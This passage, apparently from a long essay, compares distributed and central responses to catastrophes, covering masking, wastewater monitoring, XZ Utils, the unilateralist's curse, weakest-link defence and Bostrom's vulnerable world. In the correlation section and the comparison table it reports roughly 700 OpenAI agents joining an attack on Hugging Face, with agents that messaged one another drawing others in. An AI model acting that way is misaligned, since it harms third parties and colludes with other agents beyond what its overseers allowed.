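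If each infected person in the earlier calculation infects two others after five days, each round of new infections is twice as large as the last. The table shows the size of the twentieth round, on day 100, if something reduces transmission from the start.

| Cut in transmission | People infected by each case | New infections on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 105 million |
| 10% | 1.8 | 12.7 million |
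| 25% | 1.5 | 333,000 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 100 |

A measure much too weak to stop an epidemic can thus save a great many people before a vaccine arrives. The calculation assumes that everyone keeps the measure up for 100 days and that it is in place on the first day, which is the difficult part.

The largest trial of community masking took place in 600 villages in Bangladesh in 2020 and 2021, with almost 350,000 adults. Researchers gave out free masks and had people promote them, which raised proper mask-wearing from 13 to 42 per cent. Symptomatic infections confirmed by a blood test fell by about 9 per cent. That figure can't go straight into the table, because it measures illness in a village rather than transmission from each case, but it suggests a modest benefit even when most people don't wear a mask. Medical respirators filter better, and a person can decide alone to wear one, but somebody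 has to have bought it beforehand. Early in 2020 the American national stockpile held only about 1 per cent of the respirators officials thought a severe pandemic would require. By January 2022 it held about 750 million, enough for the government to give away 400 million.

Cleaner indoor air requires less effort from people because it works while they do other things. In 2020 two American engineers, Richard Corsi and Jim Rosenthal, designed a cheap air cleaner that anyone can make from a household fan and furnace filters, and parents and teachers built them for classrooms. But in a federal survey in early 2022, two years into the pandemic, only 38.5 per cent of American public schools had replaced or upgraded their ventilation systems, and only 28.2 per cent used high-grade portable filters in classrooms. Engineers published a standard for controlling airborne infection in buildings in 2023,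 but it is voluntary unless a local building code adopts it.

Wastewater monitoring could shorten the first step of the response, because infected people shed many viruses into the sewers whether or not they see a doctor. In 2022 British scientists repeatedly found poliovirus in London's sewage. Health officials offered an extra vaccine dose to children aged one to nine, and no case of paralysis appeared in the city. The American programme, which began in 2020, grew to more than 1,000 sites serving well over a third of the population. In 2025 the US government proposed cutting the programme's budget from about $125 million a year to $25 million.

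London's scientists knew to look for polio and had a vaccine ready when they found it. Most sewage tests also search for particular known germs, so they could miss an engineered one. Reading all the genetic material in a sample can reveal something unfamiliar, but it costs more and far fewer sites do it. It may also detect a rare virus only after many people have caught it and several of the 20 doublings have happened.

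## What the cases share and where they differ

Response times in the seven cases range from minutes to centuries, so an average would be meaningless. The table compares the cases on the same points. Nuclear fallout and bomb material have separate rows because they turned out so differently. In the table, "the centre" includes a company that controls its own product.

| Case | Noticed first | Held the remedy | Response against harm | Early failures survivable? | What the centre supplied |
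|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | Readers (errors), popes (heresy), private writers (cruelty) | Readers for errors, rulers and courts for violence | 38 to 193 years; first mass killing after 7 | For Europe, not for the victims | Peace agreements, appeal courts, copyright |
| Flight 93 | People on board | People on board | 35 minutes against 45–55 | For the country, not for those on board | Little in time; it grounded other planes and later strengthened doors |
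| Fukushima fallout | Officials, who withheld forecasts | Government; later, residents with maps | First official forecast map 8 days after the worst fallout; iodine did its harm within days | Mostly | Evacuation, food controls, aerial surveys |
| Bomb material | Inspectors in North Korea; exiles or spies in Iran | Governments | 14 years' warning before North Korea's test, but no lasting remedy | A test, yes; a bomb on a city, no | Treaty, inspectors, export controls |
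| Open-source software | One engineer (XZ Utils); paid specialists (Heartbleed) | Maintainers, then every user | XZ: 34 days against about 60. Heartbleed: two years unnoticed, then theft within about two days | Usually | Shared numbering, warnings, some money |
| Community Notes | Users and AI writers | Volunteer raters, through X's software | 18.1 hours; half the reposts come within 6.25 | Yes | The formula and the platform |
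| AI agents | Hugging Face in its own case; developers in most others | Victims locally, developers at the source | A few days at Hugging Face, 88 days for Medicare | So far | Logs and the power to shut agents down |
| Pathogens (COVID-19) | Doctors and researchers | Companies with government money | 326 days from public genome to Britain's first vaccine; infections doubled within days | For most people; an engineered virus might be worse | Money, advance orders, rules for laboratories |

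The response clearly came in time in only two of these examples, Flight 93 and XZ Utils. The passengers on Flight 93 who noticed the danger could act on it themselves, and Andres Freund had to convince only a few distributors to withdraw two releases. In most of the other cases, the people who noticed had to persuade someone else to act, and their early warning was often wasted.

The table probably makes improvisation look more effective than it is, because a maintainer who stumbles on a backdoor becomes famous, while nobody writes about the hijacking that a locked door prevented.

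### Many searchers

Suppose n people examine a piece of software, and each has an independent chance p of finding a particular flaw. The chance that they all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so

chance that somebody finds it = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 100 people each have a 1 per cent chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent. With 300 people it is 95 per cent. This is Raymond's argument about eyeballs, and it doesn't require anybody to be especially good at finding flaws.

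Suppose the same 100 people each have a dangerous capability, such as a method for making a pathogen, and each has a 1 per cent chance of misusing it or wrongly releasing it. The chance that at least one of them does so is also 63 per cent. Wide access therefore makes misuse or wrongful release likely for the same reason that it makes it likely somebody will find a flaw.

Wider access helps both defenders and attackers, but not always equally. Suppose 90 defenders and 10 attackers are looking for the same software flaw with equal skill. A defender will find it first 90 per cent of the time. Doubling the number of people on both sides doesn't change that share, but someone finds the flaw sooner. Openness does no harm here as long as defenders outnumber attackers and can distribute a fix quickly. If no fix exists, as with some pathogens, the defenders can't cancel out the attackers, and doubling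 access doubles the number of attackers without improving the defence.

### The unilateralist's curse

People with good intentions can still release something dangerous. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which anyone can take some step alone, such as publishing a discovery, that would do more harm than good. Each person honestly estimates the step's value, but some estimates are too high. Anyone who overestimates it enough goes ahead, and the harm occurs even if everyone else holds back.

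One example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the model, each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking the step worthwhile. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50 per cent in a group of four and about 82 per cent in a group of ten. The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, which tends to be further above the true value in a larger group, even though the average of ten estimates is usually better than a single estimate, which is the idea behind trusting a jury.

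Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could share what they know, hold a vote or follow existing law. Those who can't consult one another could each require a higher estimated value before acting. In one version of the model, somebody deciding alone should act whenever the estimated value is above zero, but each of four people should act only when it is more than one standard deviation of the error above zero.

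Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, removes much of the harm. The tallest person is no wiser than the others, but one person has fewer chances to be wrong than five. This seems a better argument for central control of dangerous steps than any claim that officials know more. It is also a good argument against central control of searching, because one searcher with a 1 per cent chance of finding the flaw will nearly always miss it.

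The same problem can paralyse a central authority. If any of five members can veto a good decision, and each has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the chance of at least one mistaken veto is 58 per cent. Vetoes in the UN Security Council often reflect national interests rather than honest mistakes, so mistaken vetoes are hardly the main reason referring Iran there has limited force. But a body whose members can each block its decisions lacks the advantage of a single decision-maker.

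The historical record counts against the principle of conformity. Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm so far, but suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars may have once deferred too much to authority, in which case some rashness was healthy. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, emphasizes their concession.

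Edward Holmes and Helen Chu's colleagues both helped in early 2020 by acting without official permission, which supports the case for bottom-up action. The horsepox research supports it less, because the worst possible mistake was more serious. A wrong test result can hurt a patient, and the coronavirus was spreading whether or not anyone published its genome, but a published method for building a relative of smallpox stays available to everyone.

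### When people make the same mistake

The formula assumes that each person succeeds or fails independently. But people read the same books, use the same tools and assume that somebody else has checked. The table shows the results if each person still has a 1 per cent chance of success, but people are in groups of ten who always notice or miss the same things.

| Number of people | Chance of at least one success, all independent | Same, in groups of ten who think alike |
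|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

A hundred people who think alike in this way find only as much as ten independent searchers would. This may explain how a serious flaw can last for years in code that millions of people use. It also suggests that running a thousand copies of one AI model won't give a company a thousand independent reviews, though repeated runs vary somewhat. Several different tools would probably find more flaws.

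Correlation lowers the chance of misuse in the same way, since there are fewer separate opportunities for somebody to go wrong. But it doesn't change the average number of people who go wrong, which is still one out of 100. If people go wrong in groups of ten, then about nine times out of ten nobody misuses the capability, and about one time in ten, ten people misuse it together.

Errors can also spread from one actor to the next. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in the July incident joined the attack on Hugging Face. If each agent had independently had a 1 per cent chance of joining, about 12 would have joined. The agents were mostly copies of the same model and were messaging one another, so the first few to attack made others more likely to follow.

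Voting also works less well when voters' errors are correlated. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote corrects individual biases only if those biases are at least partly independent. If all the scientists in a field share a blind spot, they can vote unanimously for a mistake.

### Best effort, total effort and weakest link

In the formula, one success is enough, but many protective tasks need more. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways individual efforts can combine. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Varian, illustrates them with city walls. If a city has several walls, its safety depends on the highest one (best effort). If everyone helps strengthen a single wall, safety depends on their combined work (total effort). If that wall varies in height, safety depends on the lowest part, where the enemy will climb over (weakest link).

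Most of the seven cases contain tasks of more than one type.

| Case | Best effort | Total effort | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | Discovering an error | Correcting maps and books | Keeping peace between armed rulers |
| 11 September | Learning about the other crashes by phone | Rushing the cockpit, evacuating Manhattan | Keeping every hijacker off a plane |
| Nuclear technology | Spotting a secret plant | Mapping fallout | Guarding every stock of bomb material |
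| Software | Finding a flaw | Patching separate machines | Patching every machine on one company's network |
| Community Notes | Writing a good note | Rating it | Resisting capture of one camp's votes |
| AI | Recognising a dangerous capability | Improving defences at many organisations | Keeping a dangerous model from being released |
| Pathogens | Sequencing a virus, inventing a vaccine | Masks, vaccination, cleaner air | Screening DNA orders |

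Networked people do well in most of the first two columns. One person, such as Freund, is enough to find a backdoor, and each extra boat in New York harbour carries more people across. But a best-effort task can cost billions. Only a large company or a government could pay for vaccine trials, even though anyone might notice a new disease, so having many participants helps only if at least one of them can afford the job.

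In the last column, extra participants make failure more likely. Even if each of the 38 DNA suppliers in the 2024 test had had an independent 99 per cent chance of refusing the order, the chance of all 38 refusing would have been only about 68 per cent (0.99^38). Varian reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that people's costs differ. As more people take part, systems that depend on total effort become more reliable, while systems that depend on the weakest link become less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom being careful is very expensive.

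His model also predicts who will do the work. When the outcome depends on total effort or the best single effort, the person with the most to gain relative to the burden of the work does all of it, and the others free-ride. Companies free-rode on OpenSSL much as the model predicts, relying on it while giving it almost nothing. But the people who worked on it weren't the ones with the most to gain, so the model doesn't fully explain why people volunteer.

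*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found in laboratory experiments that people free-rode least in weakest-link tasks and most in best-effort ones. This makes sense, because people have a good reason to contribute when they know that one person's laziness will hurt the whole group. Hirshleifer thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters.

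This and Sandler (2020) can both be right, though they may seem to conflict. Sandler sorted the tasks of the COVID-19 pandemic by the same types and judged best-effort tasks more likely to turn out well than weakest-link ones. If one company succeeds at a best-effort task such as developing a vaccine, nearly everyone else can free-ride and still get it. A weakest-link task can fail because one country can't afford to do its share or doesn't want to, even if nearly all the others do theirs.

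Rules can help even if officials don't notice a danger themselves. Varian shows that for total-effort tasks, the law can get the right amount of care by charging the damage to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. For a break-in by an AI agent, that is usually the developer, which can see and stop the agent when nobody else can. Charging damages to an unpaid programmer would make the programmer quit. For weakest-link tasks, he finds that simple liability isn't enough, so a court has to set a standard of care that everyone must meet. Compulsory screening of DNA orders would be such a standard.

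### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A standard of care works for 38 suppliers, but Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would happen if anyone on Earth could be the weakest link. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that anyone can make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He can't persuade other physicists to keep the secret without telling them what it is. A government could shut physics departments, but students would work out why. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Extortionists, nihilists and curious people would then destroy many cities.

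Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. People have drawn many white balls (good inventions) and some grey ones (harmful or mixed), but never a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over ten years.

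In his view, the world is currently exposed because police can't reliably stop every individual, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He also considers dangers that ordinary motives could produce, such as a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever country attacks first, or pollution that benefits each polluter but collectively ruins everyone. An experiment could also destroy the world by accident.

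Bostrom thinks a complete halt to invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Changing people's motives wouldn't help much with easy nukes either. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, a world of 8 billion would have 8,000 such people, and dissuading half of them would leave 4,000. He suggests that halving their number might reduce this type of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, since nobody knows in advance whether one such person could cause devastation or whether it would take thousands.

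That leaves extremely effective policing and strong global governance. Bostrom illustrates the first with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI systems analyse the recordings and send anything suspicious to human officers. Because a new danger might give only days or hours of warning, such a system would have to be in place beforehand, even if governments left most of it switched off. He also suggests more modest measures, including having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for customers, so that fewer people own the machines that make it.

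Bostrom acknowledges that the Panopticon could be as bad as what it prevents, and he calls a surveillance system on standby "turnkey totalitarianism". A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He proposes safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use the system, but he doesn't claim that they would work. He says he is leaving the overall balance of arguments open.

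The surveillance system might also fail to stop attackers. Suppose it monitors 8 billion people, including the 8,000 who would destroy a city, and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. That produces 8 million false suspects, or about a thousand for each real one. If it also misses 1 per cent of the real ones, 80 people still get through, which is far too many if one of them could kill billions. The cases give no reason to expect better. In the 11 September, Fukushima and OpenAI cases, the authorities already had important information, and more cameras wouldn't have made them use it well.

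Nobody has tested the hypothesis, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball so far to luck, but a world with no black balls would have the same history. Another quiet century wouldn't refute him either, because the next invention could still be a black ball. The economist Robin Hanson (2018, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and adds that it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false. That seems right, and this uncertainty supports checking DNA orders, which is cheap and easy to reverse, much better than it supports a worldwide surveillance system that might be impossible to switch off.

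### Defensive acceleration

Bostrom also offers a milder approach, which he calls differential technological development. Even if people eventually invent everything they can, the order matters, so they should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. His examples of protective work include monitoring disease outbreaks and filtering air.

In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, built a broader programme called d/acc on the second half of this idea. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic. He wants technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, and prefers those that people can use without trusting a central authority. Secure software, cleaner indoor air and Community Notes all fit this description. This is a good reply to Bostrom because a world that can absorb an attack doesn't need to watch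 everybody who might attempt one.

Varian's model of attack and defence gives it partial support. Each side compares the cost of more effort with what it would gain. If defence is cheap enough relative to its benefit, the attacker gives up, and otherwise the defender has to go all out. Making defence cheaper can therefore end the contest instead of just prolonging it. But in this model, an attacker who wants destruction badly enough, the kind Bostrom worries about, won't give up unless defence is extremely cheap.

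Buterin restated the idea in January 2025 and added proposals for dangerous AI. He favoured making users, operators and developers legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from several international bodies, which could stop all the chips at once but not just those of one owner. This is a surprisingly powerful central control for an advocate of decentralisation to propose, though the all-or-nothing design makes it harder for officials to use against a rival.

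Defensive acceleration needs some central authority for more ordinary reasons too. Somebody has to pay for protection that benefits everyone, and voluntary payments are unreliable because people can benefit without contributing. Inventing a defence also doesn't ensure that people will adopt it. Two years into the pandemic, most American public schools still weren't using good portable air filters. And many tools aren't clearly defensive. An AI system that finds software flaws helps whichever side uses it first, so somebody has to decide who counts as a defender before defenders can be given a head start.

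### Where polycentric governance fails

Most of the cases combined distributed and top-down methods. The boat captains in New York harbour worked with the Coast Guard, programmers identify software flaws by numbers from a government-funded list, and volunteers write notes on X under the company's rules. The assault on Flight 93 came closest to a purely distributed response, although the passengers relied on telephones and news from the ground. Nuclear accounting is the most centralised, but exiles and buyers of satellite images also contribute information.

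Even enthusiasts for leaderless action cite examples that combine it with top-down control. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Bonabeau and Stephenson (2007) argue that networks of citizens handle unpredictable disasters better than a chain of command does. Their evidence includes Hurricane Katrina, when volunteers in small boats rescued nearly 4,000 people. But they also praise the Coast Guard, a military service whose operating principles let units begin rescues without waiting for express permission. Their one working model is an alert network in Portland, Oregon, that passed emergency warnings to schools, hospitals and willing members of the public. Users could also warn one another, but each agency controlled its own alerts and nobody could take part anonymously.

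Bonabeau and Stephenson go too far in calling the passengers' revolt on Flight 93 the only effective response on 11 September, because they leave out the air traffic controllers who cleared the airspace.

Having several centres can also leave gaps between them. On the same morning, the aviation agency and the military each had its own chain of command, and requests for help were supposed to go up both. This polycentric structure was slower than either a single command or a group of passengers.

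When centres are independent, people refused by one can also go to another. Customers turned away by the voluntary DNA consortium, for example, can buy from suppliers outside it. Elinor Ostrom's fisheries lasted because they had boundaries and could punish outsiders who ignored the rules, whereas the consortium can't stop anyone from trading outside it.

A governance system can also decay while its formal structure stays intact. The geographer Tiffany Morrison's 2017 study of the Great Barrier Reef found that a network of public bodies and agreements could remain dense and stable even as its effectiveness changed greatly. The number of centres therefore doesn't show whether any of them still has the money or political support to do its job.

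Readers discussing a Cosmos Institute essay raise a related worry about capture. One says that when cryptocurrency projects let token holders vote on decisions, large holders and organised factions tend to take over. Another argues that hospitals, insurers and professional bodies can resist a powerful company only if their staff can refuse it without losing their livelihoods. These are opinions rather than studies, but the second fits the AI incidents quite well; for example, METR and Redwood could examine OpenAI's logs only on OpenAI's terms.
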